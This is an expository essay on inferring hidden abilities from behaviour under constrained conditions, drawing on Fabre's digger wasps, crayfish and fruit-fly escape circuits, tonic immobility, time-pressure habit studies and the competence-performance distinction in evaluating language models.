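# Inferring hidden competencies from behaviour observed under constrained conditions

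## What a performance can and cannot show about an ability

We have to judge what an animal, an infant or a computer program can do mostly from what it does. But behaviour also depends on the circumstances of the observation, such as how much time the subject had, whether it was frightened, and whether it could reach the lever. Psychologists who study animals and young children have long argued about when we can safely infer ability from behaviour, and people who test AI systems now face the same question. The digger wasp is a good first example because people were mistaken about it for so long.

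### The wasp and the cricket

A female *Sphex* wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold and goes inside. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her larvae. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She brought it back to the threshold and went in again without it. Fabre repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

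Philosophers and cognitive scientists later came to use this as a standard proof that insect behaviour is rigid. Daniel Dennett wrote about it repeatedly over some thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) went back to the original reports and found that the results had been mixed from the start.

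Fabre had also tried the trick at a second colony, some distance from the first. A wasp there went through the routine two or three times, then seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. At a third site the next day, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the flexible wasps were the exception. He gave no reason, though this suited his belief that insects act from fixed instinct. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then repeated the experiment on an American *Sphex* that hunts grasshoppers. Their wasp took the prey straight in at the fifth attempt on one day, after four removals on the next, and after seven on the last.

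The popular version omits both results, which disappeared in separate retellings. In 1931, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells told the story of the forty repeats in *The Science of Life*. They left out Fabre's second colony but mentioned the Peckhams in the same paragraph. Wooldridge, an engineer who had taken up writing about the brain, retold the story in 1963 in nearly the same words, but cut both the Peckhams and Fabre's name. Most of his readers took the story from him and, without Fabre's name, had no easy way to check it.

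Some wasps do get stuck repeating the visit, but many do not. In the 1930s and 1940s the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repeats from a related digger wasp before the wasp broke the pattern. Walter Teschner, working with another species in the 1950s, never got more than three or four. The most systematic test that Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen positions around the burrow. Twelve repeated their visit every time, ten broke the loop, and the other nine gave up searching or dropped out for other reasons. Even a wasp that gets stuck may be flexible about other things. Baerends found that his wasps could inspect several nests, remember the state of each, and adjust how many caterpillars they brought to it, sometimes into the following day.

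### Competence, performance and auxiliary demands

Cognitive scientists distinguish a subject's *competence*, or ability, which is what it can do under favourable conditions, from its *performance*, which is what it does on a given occasion under given conditions. The retellers confused the two when they presented the performance Fabre recorded as a limit on competence.

Teschner noticed that some digger wasps use the visit below to turn round, so that they come out head first and ready to grip the prey. To pass the cricket test, a wasp with this habit must register that she has already looked inside and also learn to turn at the mouth of the tunnel. This new manoeuvre is an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires besides the ability being tested, such as reaching, staying calm or answering in a set format. Fabre's reports do not settle whether his wasps were turning round in the tunnel,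 so nobody can tell how far the need to turn explains why they kept repeating the visit.

*Under-attribution* is denying a subject an ability it has, and *over-attribution* is crediting it with one it lacks. Writers who concluded from Fabre's first colony that no *Sphex* can skip the second visit were under-attributing. Someone who watched only the undisturbed routine and inferred that the wasp understands what her larvae will need would risk over-attribution, much like the admirers of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

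The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defined competence as a speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language and performance as the actual use of language in concrete situations. Performance would reflect competence directly only in an idealised speaker with no memory limits or lapses of attention. Real speech is full of false starts and abandoned sentences, so linguists have to infer the underlying system of rules from it. They cannot rely on asking speakers, because people's reports about their own linguistic knowledge may be wrong. Chomsky's competence is a body of knowledge, so it is narrower than "what a subject can do under favourable conditions", but both have to be inferred from imperfect performance.

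Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. Developmental psychologists therefore used a test that didn't require infants to use their hands. They showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, and the infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, compares this with a case that had the opposite result. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. A project therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Removing the physical obstacle revealed an ability in the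 infants, while in Nim's case it gave better grounds for thinking the ability was absent.

Firestone complained that people who compared humans with machines rarely took this trouble. Image-recognition networks of the time would label a patch of patterned noise "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, and critics took such errors as a sign that the networks' vision was nothing like ours. But a network of this kind has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer "black and white bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same sort of list, people agreed with the network's label more often than chance would predict. Other failures could not be explained by such constraints. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a trivial task for a person, and every network scored at or near chance.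 People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and blurry vision could not explain the result, which Firestone accepted as a deep difference between them.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, stress that someone can perform well without competence or perform badly despite having it. A student may do well on an exam by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly. Researchers who study humans watch for both possibilities, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost exclusively to explain away successes. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which also addresses the worry that a program cannot "know" anything.

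An obstacle counts as "auxiliary" only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. A study by Hu and Frank examined an obstacle that meets both conditions. To find out whether a language model tracks grammar, researchers can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing the probabilities often gave better results. Explicitly judging a sentence is a separate skill from following the grammar, so asking the question required the model to do something extra.

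Other cases are harder to judge. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models had no general competence in analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf think the counting could explain the drop. They may be right, but a critic who thinks tracking positions is part of solving such a puzzle has no reason to excuse the models' errors.

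Whether an error counts against a claimed ability depends largely on what the claim was. Language models are known for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens the error to a limit of perception rather than of thought. That is fair if the claim is about reasoning, but the error does count against a claim that the system can proofread a label, because proofreading requires seeing the letters.

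### From behaviour to conclusion

A sound inference from behaviour to ability has four parts: the behaviour observed, the conditions that shaped it, the competing explanations, and the strongest conclusion still justified given those explanations. Competing explanations for a success, called *rival explanations*, account for it without the claimed ability, while those for a failure attribute it to something other than a lack of the ability.

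In Fabre's first colony, one wasp went back into her burrow each of the forty times he moved her prey a few inches, and the others he tried there were just as persistent. Perhaps these wasps cannot skip the visit, or perhaps they need it in order to turn round. Teschner pointed out that parasites are a regular danger, which would make a fresh inspection worthwhile, and Brockmann thought the fixed routine was almost certainly a response to prey that easily gets stuck in the nest. Fabre's observations rule out none of these explanations. They support the conclusion that wasps in that colony, disturbed in that way, will keep to the routine for a very long time. That is a good finding, but it falls far short of showing that "insects are automata".

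According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, the philosopher Julian Reiss holds that support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives the evidence has eliminated and how credible those alternatives were. A single performance seldom eliminates many. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives the example of an agent searching a simulated 3D world for a reward that has gone out of sight. The agent may fail because it does not represent hidden objects as still existing, because its memory is too short, or because it navigates badly. That failure alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Testing the agent on a set of tasks that depend on these abilities to different degrees can, and the paper's method estimates several abilities at once from the pattern of results. Conditions can also limit what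 an observer sees of an animal's abilities. An animal that bolts from a sudden threat, for example, shows only how it bolts.

Researchers who can examine an AI model's internals have a further kind of evidence. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels: what the model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model uses that information. A model may pass a test of whether it can follow another person's false belief because it tracks beliefs, or because the test and its answers were in its training data. If researchers can find the belief encoded inside the model, alter it, and see the answer change to match, memorisation becomes a much less plausible explanation. Evidence this strong is still scarce, and most of it comes from small models and narrow tasks. Outsiders studying the large commercial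 systems usually have only behaviour to go on, as Fabre did.

### Is a hidden competence an empty posit?

Someone who defends a claim of ability by blaming one failure on the conditions could do the same for every failure. This is an old complaint in the study of child language. In *Grammatical competence is not a psychologically valid construct*, Brooks (2004) describes the frustration of developmental psychologists with universal grammar, the theory that children are born with the basic principles of grammar. She writes that its proponents do not treat children's errors as evidence against it, since errors may always come from something other than grammatical competence. The same reasoning could be used to credit any animal with any ability. A competence that shows itself under no conditions explains nothing, and nobody could find out that it was missing.

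The objection is right that the distinction can be abused, but that is not a reason to abandon it. A claim of hidden competence is useful if it names a change of conditions under which the subject will succeed, and if failure under those conditions counts against the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson asked for much the same thing in 1990. They held that to identify the mental states behind an animal's action, a researcher has to establish what the animal would have done if its circumstances had differed in certain specifiable ways. The suggestion that chimpanzees lack only the vocal tract for language met this standard, because it predicted that a chimpanzee taught to sign would master the syntax. Nim was taught to sign but did not master it.

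The named change must also leave the subject to do the task. A student who fails at mental arithmetic may fairly use pen and paper, but not a worked solution. One success under the new conditions is not enough, because it could be luck. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin say that a machine-learning system has a capability just when it would *reliably* succeed if it "tried", and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their account.

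Some researchers would go further and count any failure against the ability. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) define competence as answering correctly across a whole family of problems that share one rule, whatever their size or wording. In their test, a model is told who is in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people and must say whether one particular person is in front of another. Each problem comes in two equivalent wordings. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the problems correctly in the original wording, but it got both wordings right in only 56.8% of the pairs that could be scored. GPT-5.4 averaged 77.1% on the original wording across all sizes with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 99.9% with reasoning effort set high. In a separate set with 2,048 people and a changed presentation, it scored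 94.0% at high effort on the original wording but only 65.0% on the equivalent one.

Whether GPT-5.4 has the competence depends on the definition. If competence means what a system can do under favourable conditions, GPT-5.4 clearly has it for lines of up to 1,024 people, and its poor score without reasoning reflects the conditions. In Jiang and Zhai's sense, it lacks the competence because it fails somewhere in the family. These answers are compatible because the first concerns what the model can do, and the second concerns whether a user can count on it to apply the rule every time. A finite experiment can show that a model fails Jiang and Zhai's condition but cannot show that it fully meets the condition, since the family has no largest member.

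## Why urgent and extreme stimuli bring out the simplest behaviour

An animal under attack may have only a few hundredths of a second to get away. Many species have a *fast pathway* for such moments, a neural circuit that produces a quick, stereotyped response and can pre-empt slower, more flexible control. Tests that use *urgent stimuli*, which leave the animal very little time to respond, will therefore mostly show the fast pathway at work. *Extreme stimuli* are unusually strong, such as a hard blow, a strong shock or physical restraint. They can also narrow the range of behaviour, but not always because time is short.

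The effect of urgency is clearest in crayfish and fruit flies, because neuroscientists know which neurons drive their fast response and can record from those neurons or switch them off.

### A crayfish's tail-flips

A crayfish escapes by snapping its tail under its body, which shoots it through the water. Two of the circuits that produce this tail-flip depend on giant neurons, and a third does not. The giant neurons' axons, the long fibres that carry their signals, are 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres thick in adults, and signals travel faster along thick axons.

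*The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (Herberholz, 2022) describes how Jeff Wine and Frank Krasne found in 1972 what triggers each escape circuit. They implanted electrodes in freely moving crayfish, then tapped, pinched and touched the animals in different places. A sharp tap on the abdomen fired the lateral giant neurons and sent the animal up and forwards. A tap near the head fired the medial giants and sent it backwards. Both tail-flips began about 4 milliseconds after the tap and looked much the same every time. Stimuli that built up gradually triggered *non-giant* tail-flips, which began after about 200 milliseconds and varied in direction and angle.

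It takes a sharp tap to set off the lateral giant because of how it is wired. When something strikes the tail, the hairs that cover it bend and excite sensory neurons. Some of their signals reach the lateral giant through electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells with almost no delay. The lateral giant responds most strongly when many signals arrive together, as they do after a tap but not after a slow push. One impulse in it is enough to activate the motor neurons that bend the tail. Immediately afterwards, the lateral giant inhibits itself for tens of milliseconds, so strongly that no input can make it fire again until the flip is over. Without this inhibition, the flip might set off another one, because the movement stimulates the hairs.

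Speed helps against real predators. Experimenters put young crayfish in a small tank with dragonfly nymphs, which hunt them, and used electrodes in the water to tell which circuit produced each flip. When a strike set off a giant-neuron flip, the crayfish got away in 44 to 50% of attacks. Only five of the 38 attacks set off a slower, non-giant flip, and the crayfish escaped one of those five (20%). Once caught, a crayfish often made a series of non-giant flips and broke free, which raised the overall escape rate to about 80%.

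*Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* (Herberholz and Marquart, 2012) reports that these crayfish showed no vigilance before the strike and made no attempt to avoid the nymph. Yet their non-giant flips began sooner after a nymph's strike than after a tap with a hand-held probe, while their giant flips began about as quickly in both cases. Herberholz and Marquart suggest that the crayfish had registered the approaching nymph and prepared the slower, non-giant system. If so, this preparation showed in their reaction times but not in their movements before the strike. But the evidence is thin. It comes from those five attacks, and the experimenters used gentle taps to bring out non-giant flips, so the force of the blow could explain the difference.

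### A fruit fly's short and long take-offs

A fruit fly that sees something looming towards it can also take off in more than one way. In a long take-off, it positions its legs and wings before it jumps, then flies off fairly steadily. In a short take-off, it prepares less and leaves the ground within 7 milliseconds of first raising its wings, but its flight is less stable. The short take-off depends on the giant fibres, a pair of neurons with thick axons that run from the brain to the nerve cord.

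Chai, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation*, tested whether the giant fibres help keep flies alive. They bred flies that made an extra potassium channel in these two neurons, which stopped the neurons from firing. They showed the flies a dark disc that expanded as an approaching object would. Normal flies mostly made short take-offs, whether the disc expanded slowly or quickly. Flies with silenced fibres were less likely to take off, and those that did almost always made a long take-off. Someone who watched only the normal flies would have seen far fewer long take-offs, even though those flies also had the neurons for them.

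The researchers then put 100 normal flies and 100 silenced ones in a box with ten damselflies caught at a pond that morning. To tell the flies apart, they had clipped the left wing tip in one group and the right in the other, and they switched the sides between trials. After eight hours the damselflies had eaten more silenced flies than normal ones. In control trials where all the flies had the same genes, it made no difference which wing the researchers had clipped.

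Videos of individual attacks supported the same conclusion. Silenced flies escaped about half as often as normal ones, although the cameras recorded only 31 usable attacks. When the damselfly's top speed was below average, every normal fly escaped but silenced flies often didn't, and the damselflies got closer to them than to normal flies.

Chai and colleagues went back to the recordings with the expanding disc and noted when each fly first raised its wings and when its jumping legs left the ground. Flies with and without working giant fibres began to move at about the same time, but when the disc expanded quickly, those with working fibres left the ground sooner. The giant fibre had shortened the take-off sequence but not the reaction time. Biologists had generally assumed that giant neurons help an animal by making it react sooner, and earlier work on crayfish and zebrafish supports this.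 The fly comparison leaves out flies that never took off, and there were more of those among the silenced flies, so the shorter sequence may not be the only reason that normal flies survived better.

In the researchers' working model, two signals race each other. Neurons with thinner axons respond first, while the approaching object still looks fairly small, and on their own they produce a long take-off. The giant fibre fires only when the object spans about 40 degrees of the fly's view. But its signal travels faster and goes directly to the motor neurons, while the thinner neurons probably act through intermediate cells, so the later signal can overtake the earlier one. If the object approaches slowly, the giant fibre doesn't fire and the fly completes the long take-off.

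### What a cricket gives up by jumping

Crickets sometimes run and sometimes jump from the same stimulus, so researchers can measure what they lose by choosing the faster action. Sato, Shidara and Ogawa (2019), in *Trade-off between motor performance and behavioural flexibility in the action selection*, blew a short puff of air at each of ten crickets twenty times. The crickets ran in 53% of trials and jumped in 38%. Jumping crickets started sooner, moved faster and went farther. They also headed away from the puff just as accurately as running crickets, although the researchers had expected running to be better aimed. These measurements therefore showed no advantage to running.

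The crickets' responses to a second puff suggested a reason. When it came 100 milliseconds after the first, while the crickets were still moving, those that had run responded more often than those that had jumped. When it came after 400 milliseconds, once the first escape was over, the two groups responded equally often. Sato and colleagues point out that a running cricket always has at least one foot on the ground and can change course, while a jumping cricket has nothing to push against.

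The jumping crickets may well have felt the second puff. To show that it has noticed a new threat, a cricket must respond, and responding requires a foot on the ground. This is an auxiliary demand of the test that a cricket in mid-air cannot meet. An observer who concluded from the missing response that the crickets had not noticed the puff would be making an error of under-attribution.

In an earlier study with a weaker puff, the same laboratory saw almost only running. With the stronger puff, crickets also jumped, which is faster than running but less adjustable. However, the experiment used a nozzle instead of a predator and did not measure survival. It shows that jumping leaves a cricket less able to respond to a second attack, but it does not show that crickets choose between running and jumping for that reason.

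### Why the simple response can be the right one

A damselfly that spans 40 degrees of a fly's view is about 3 millimetres away. At the average top speed of the attacks Chai and colleagues filmed, it covers this distance in about 18 milliseconds, and its legs reach the fly sooner. A fly that used this time to prepare a steadier flight would often be caught before it could take off.

Working out a better response also takes time. Herberholz and Marquart explain that signals are delayed at each connection between neurons, and that a circuit of a few large neurons keeps these delays short. The usual view is that more flexible control needs more computation and therefore starts later. Wine and Krasne (1972), in *The Organization of Escape Behaviour in the Crayfish*, thought that selection for speed had probably made escape reflexes about as simple as they could be while still working. On that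 account, the tail-flip is simple because predators strike quickly, and its simplicity doesn't show what else the crayfish can do.

When a driver stamps on the brake because a child has run into the road, we cannot tell from that whether she can do anything else. An animal with a large repertoire and an animal with only the reflex would behave alike in those few milliseconds, so seeing the reflex is hardly evidence for one over the other. Biologists know that crayfish can vary the direction of their escape because they have seen the animals do it, after gradual stimuli and in the jaws of a predator. Seeing only the giant-neuron flip would have given them no reason to think so.

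The crayfish's escape flip is a simple reflex once it starts, but whether it starts depends on what else is going on. The brain steadily inhibits the lateral giants, and it can raise or lower that inhibition to make a flip harder or easier to trigger. Herberholz reports that the threshold shifts according to whether a feeding crayfish could keep hold of its food while fleeing. In fights, the losing animal's lateral giants become much harder to fire. A foraging crayfish that sees an approaching shadow may freeze instead of flipping. Someone who studies only the form of the flip will find a fixed reflex and miss this dependence on context.

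### When a predator already has hold of the animal

Restraint can make an animal stop moving altogether, which is simpler than a jump. In *tonic immobility*, an animal that a predator has seized, or that a person has turned over and held down, stays still after the grip loosens. To study this in the laboratory, an experimenter typically holds the animal on its back for between fifteen seconds and a minute, lets go, and times how long it takes to get up. Some animals stay down so long that many researchers end the trial at ten minutes. Lack of time cannot explain stillness that lasts this long.

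In the review *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, Woodruff (2025) argues that the onset of this state is a reflex response to strong touch and pressure, probably organised in the brainstem, and that we need not suppose the animal is pretending to be dead. Immobility is also the last in a series of defences. In studies with dogs and human handlers, opossums fled when the attacker came within about five metres. At less than two metres they turned to face it, growled and bared their teeth. They became immobile every time a dog seized them, and in 67% of trials when a person did. A researcher who observed opossums only after seizing them would not have seen the earlier defences.

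Staying still can save an animal's life. In one study, red foxes caught 50 ducks, all of which became immobile, and 29 survived. Some foxes put the duck down and wandered off, some hid it under loose vegetation, and some left it to chase another bird. One fox laid a mallard down twice to go after a second one, and the first escaped to a pond while he was catching the other. The study had no struggling ducks for comparison, so it cannot show how many lives immobility saved. But cats given a choice between a motionless quail and a moving one went for the moving bird in 14 of 16 trials.

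There is good evidence that an immobile animal still takes in its surroundings. The ducks lifted their heads and looked around while they lay there. Chicks stayed immobile longer the closer they were to a stuffed hawk, and recovered sooner when experimenters had taped over its eyes. Green anoles, which are small lizards, recovered sooner when there were leaves nearby to hide in.

The hawk may have prolonged the chicks' immobility simply by frightening them before they were restrained, after which they took in nothing more. Electric shocks and loud noises before restraint also prolong immobility. An experiment with rabbits is harder to explain this way. The investigator first made each rabbit immobile, and only then either left or sat down at one of three distances from it. The farther away he was, the sooner the rabbit recovered. Rabbits also recovered faster when their home cage was 40 centimetres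 away than when it was farther off or absent. They often hopped into the nearby cage after getting up, but in the other conditions they stayed where they were.

How much thinking this requires is disputed. The biologist Gordon Burghardt took similar results from hognose snakes, which writhe and turn over before going still, as evidence that the snake wants its predator to believe it is dead. Woodruff rejects this because the experiments changed only how long the immobility lasted, and a snake that registers the threat and waits for it to pass would behave in the same way. He thinks the animal may hold simple beliefs about danger and safety that affect when it gets up, but acknowledges that the results can also be described without mentioning beliefs. The rabbits' behaviour supports the modest conclusion that an animal can monitor its surroundings while showing almost no sign of it.

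Woodruff also objects to the assumption that whatever an animal does in an emergency must be useful. There is evidence that the immobility protects prey, but he found none that the snake's writhing does. In the only published encounter he could find, a kingsnake attacked and ate the performing hognose without hesitation.

Restraint does not make every animal's behaviour simpler. When experimenters hold a crayfish, its giant neurons become harder to fire, unless the connections from the brain have been cut. According to Herberholz, the likely reason, not yet confirmed, is that the giant and non-giant circuits share many parts, so quieting the giant neurons frees those parts for the more variable flips. Consistent with this, young crayfish seized by a dragonfly nymph escape in more varied ways. A seized duck, by contrast, goes still, so an observer cannot predict from the strength of a stimulus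 alone whether behaviour will become simpler or more varied.

### Why the fast circuits are the famous ones

The scientific literature has the same bias as urgent tests, so it can't be relied on to fill in what they leave out. Herberholz calls the lateral giant circuit arguably one of the best understood in the animal kingdom. He writes that much remains to be learned about the medial giant circuit and that little is known about the non-giant one.

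Researchers study escape reflexes mostly for practical reasons. They can easily find a giant neuron and trace its connections outwards. The lateral giant circuit also repeats in each segment of the abdomen, and the abdominal nerve cord survives for many hours in salt solution after removal. Wine and Krasne wrote in 1972 that biologists had long favoured escape reflexes because the neurons were large enough for their electrodes. Krasne and Edwards, in *Modulation of crayfish escape reflexes I*, describe the giant-fibre part of the circuitry as ideal for analysing why an animal is more likely to act at some times than at others.

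These are sensible reasons for choosing what to study, and the work led to the first discovery of an electrical synapse. But a nerve cord in a dish is cut off from the brain, and so from the inhibition that adjusts the reflex in a living crayfish. A reader who forgets why biologists chose this reflex could easily mistake the results for a description of crayfish behaviour in general.

Researchers assumed that the giant fibre was responsible for every escape jump in fruit flies because it was the only escape circuit anyone had identified in them. Herberholz and Marquart list findings that went against this assumption. Houseflies could jump away from looming objects without any activity in their giant fibres, and fruit flies could take off in response to a smell without using theirs. In 2008 Gwyneth Card and Michael Dickinson filmed escaping fruit flies with high-speed cameras. The flies froze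 briefly, shifted their posture and raised their wings before they jumped, and the shift of posture affected the direction in which they left. Earlier observers had seen a simple jump because most of this happened too quickly to see.

Brembs (2013), in *Invertebrate behavior*, thinks the problem is general. He writes that research long seemed to confirm that invertebrates were simple and stereotyped, until scientists left something out of the traditional experiments, added something to them, or looked more closely. Decision-making appeared as soon as an experiment left the animal enough room for it. For example, whether a cockroach goes over or under an obstacle depends on what it needs, such as shelter, and on how hard the barrier is to pass. Brembs was introducing a collection of papers on invertebrate decision-making, so his examples are cases where flexibility was found. They show that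 simple-looking results can come from the design of an experiment, but they cannot show how often this happens.

An animal's behaviour also depends on its state, which a traditional experiment may hold constant without anyone noticing. Devineni and Scaplen (2022), in *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, describe how well-fed fruit flies reject the taste of acetic acid while hungry ones are attracted to it. A laboratory that tested only well-fed flies would record a fixed aversion. Urgent stimuli can also change an animal's state. After a series of strong air puffs, flies are more active for about ten minutes, and they remain easier to startle even after their activity returns to normal. A researcher who repeatedly startles the same fly may therefore be partly observing the effects of earlier trials.

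Laboratory equipment can restrict behaviour more directly. *Substrate Interactions and Free-Swimming Dynamics in the Crayfish Escape Response* notes that researchers who study movement often have to tether the animal to keep it in front of the camera. A tethered crayfish can still flip its tail, but observers can't tell where the flip would have taken it. The paper also cites a study of lizards in which top escape speeds in the laboratory did not correlate significantly with those in the field.

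## Varying time pressure and stimulus strength to reveal flexibility

An urgent test mostly brings out an animal's fast response, so finding out what else it can do requires changing the test. Researchers have learned a lot by varying the time allowed, the speed or strength of the stimulus, what else the animal stands to gain or lose, its surroundings or past experience, and the rule that determines which response is correct. If the response shifts with these conditions, it is not a fixed reaction to the stimulus alone, even if it looked like one in the original test.

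### Changing the time allowed

A *forced-response* experiment controls how long people take to respond, which telling them to hurry doesn't do. The participant hears a short series of evenly spaced tones and has to respond on the last one. The experimenter varies how long before that tone a picture appears, so the participant sometimes has more than a second to prepare and sometimes only a fraction of that.

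Hardwick and colleagues used this method in 2019 to study habits, in an experiment described in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023). One group practised pressing a particular key for each of four stimuli, for 4,000 trials over four days. Another group practised for only about 40 trials, until they knew which key went with which stimulus. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli, and everyone learned the new arrangement. When participants had little time to respond, the heavily trained group pressed the old keys more often than the briefly trained group, but the groups did not differ when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

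A tester who always allowed a full second would have found no trace of the four days' practice, while one who always rushed people might have concluded that the heavily trained group had failed to learn the new keys. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that the habit stays active but shows only when people have too little time to replace it with a slower, deliberate response.

An invented example shows how much a score can depend on timing alone. Suppose a participant using deliberate control chooses the right key 95% of the time, but deliberate control is ready in only a share F of the trials. In the other trials, the participant responds from old habit and is right only 5% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 0.95 × F + 0.05 × (1 − F). It is 14% when time is so short that F is 0.1, 50% when F is 0.5, and 86% when F is 0.9, even though the participant knows the new keys equally well in all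 three cases.

The 50% alone could reflect either habit or guessing between two keys. If there are four keys, as in Hardwick's experiment, the errors can help to distinguish these, because a person who guesses will spread errors over all three wrong keys, while a person with a habit will keep pressing the old key.

Time pressure exposes habits better in some tasks than in others. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of just under thirty people the same training over six days. Participants played a character who had to contact four organisations, each shown as a coloured building, by phone or by bicycle. The right choice earned points and a picture of people or a landscape. After 1,440 training trials, each participant took a forced-response test with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

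One group learned before the test that two of the organisations now wanted the other kind of contact. These participants gave the old response less often when they had more time, with a drop of about 28 percentage points between the shortest and longest preparation times. The other group learned that Sam had become bored with either people or landscapes, and that they should not respond to the organisations that led to those pictures. In this group, the old response became about 6 percentage points more common with extra time.

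The apparently opposite effects of time pressure on habits in the two tasks are probably misleading. Much of the increase came from two participants who did the reverse of what the instructions required. Rushed participants also tended to do nothing. At the shortest preparation times, they failed to respond in about a fifth of the trials where Sam still liked the outcome and they should have responded. Doing nothing was correct for unwanted outcomes, so this tendency could hide habitual errors.

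Rafei and colleagues corrected for it with an index that compares responses to wanted and unwanted outcomes, or to unchanged and changed organisations. Higher values mean more habitual behaviour, and a participant who always responded correctly would score 0. With extra time, the index fell from about 0.50 to 0.10 in the task where participants had to switch responses, but only from about 0.38 to 0.32 in the task where they had to withhold a response.

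Some of the remaining errors may have had little to do with habit. The task had an auxiliary demand, because participants had to remember which building led to which kind of picture to hold back at the right moment. Their scores on a test of this knowledge fell from 93% at the start of training to 79% at the end. Those who scored worse tended to make more apparent slips, although the experimenters had refreshed everyone's memory before the main test. Rafei and colleagues also had no briefly trained group like Hardwick's, so they could not tell how many of the hurried errors came from the six days of practice.

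Some people can override a habit even under a tight deadline. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people 600 milliseconds to press the key for whichever of four boxes lit up. In half of the conditions, the lights followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions. Participants were not told about the sequence, but they became faster and more accurate at it. Occasionally two boxes lit up together, and participants had to choose the one more likely to pay out. Sometimes this was the next box in the sequence, so habit and goal favoured the same choice, and sometimes it was the other box, so they conflicted.

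Participants chose the better box about 85% of the time overall, though less often when the sequence pointed to the wrong one. When Wagner and colleagues fitted statistical models to each person's choices, they found substantial evidence for 30 of the 60 people that the habit had a different influence when it conflicted with the goal. A simpler model, in which the influence stayed the same, did substantially better for only seven. Across the whole group, the difference between these models was within the margin of error. The results suggest that some people can adjust a habit in about half a second, but they are weak evidence about people in general. Wagner and colleagues also note that the adjustment may not be deliberate, because people may detect a conflict between a habit and a goal automatically, in which case the flexibility would be part of the fast process itself.

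### Changing the speed of a threat

Crayfish can become less likely to use their fast escape response as a threat gets faster, even though they have less time to react. Herberholz and Marquart describe experiments in which young crayfish searched for food in an artificial stream while a shadow swept towards them. Slower shadows mostly made them tail-flip backwards, using one of the giant-neuron circuits. As the shadows became faster, the crayfish flipped less and mostly froze.

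The fastest shadows reached a crayfish before it could begin to tail-flip, because a flip triggered by sight takes at least about 50 milliseconds to start, far longer than one triggered by a tap. Flipping also carries the animal away from the food it expects to find, so it does some harm and little good when the shadow is too fast to escape. An experimenter who used only very fast shadows might conclude that crayfish have no escape response to things they see.

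The smell of food also affected the choice. Shadows moving at 2 metres per second mostly produced tail-flips, but when the experimenters made the food odour ten times stronger, they mostly produced freezing. At 1 metre per second, when escape was easier, the extra odour made less difference. Herberholz and Marquart conclude that crayfish calculate the costs and benefits of each action, but the results do not require this explanation. The smell of food might make the giant neurons harder to fire, so that only a strong visual signal sets them off. The crayfish would then behave much as described without comparing any outcomes. The experiments do show that the response depends on both the shadow and the food, so it is not a fixed reaction to a shadow.

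Individual crayfish also responded differently to the same shadow. Some froze and others tail-flipped, even though they were the same size and had the same social and feeding history. We would therefore learn little about how crayfish in general respond from testing one animal at one speed.

Changing the stimulus can also show what an animal does before it acts. Locusts jump away from looming objects, but they must first tense opposing muscles in their hind legs for about a tenth of a second to store energy. Herberholz and Marquart report that during this time a locust can still aim the jump by adjusting its front and middle legs, or cancel it by relaxing its hind legs. Counting only completed jumps would miss this ability to cancel.

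### Adding a competing motive

Experimenters can also keep the stimulus the same and change something else that matters to the animal. The biologist Robert Elwood has used this method to test whether crustaceans respond to harmful stimuli only by reflex. In *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (2021), he defines a reflex as a short-term reaction that does not integrate information about the animal's other needs. If the same shock produces different behaviour when those needs change, the reaction is not a reflex by this definition.

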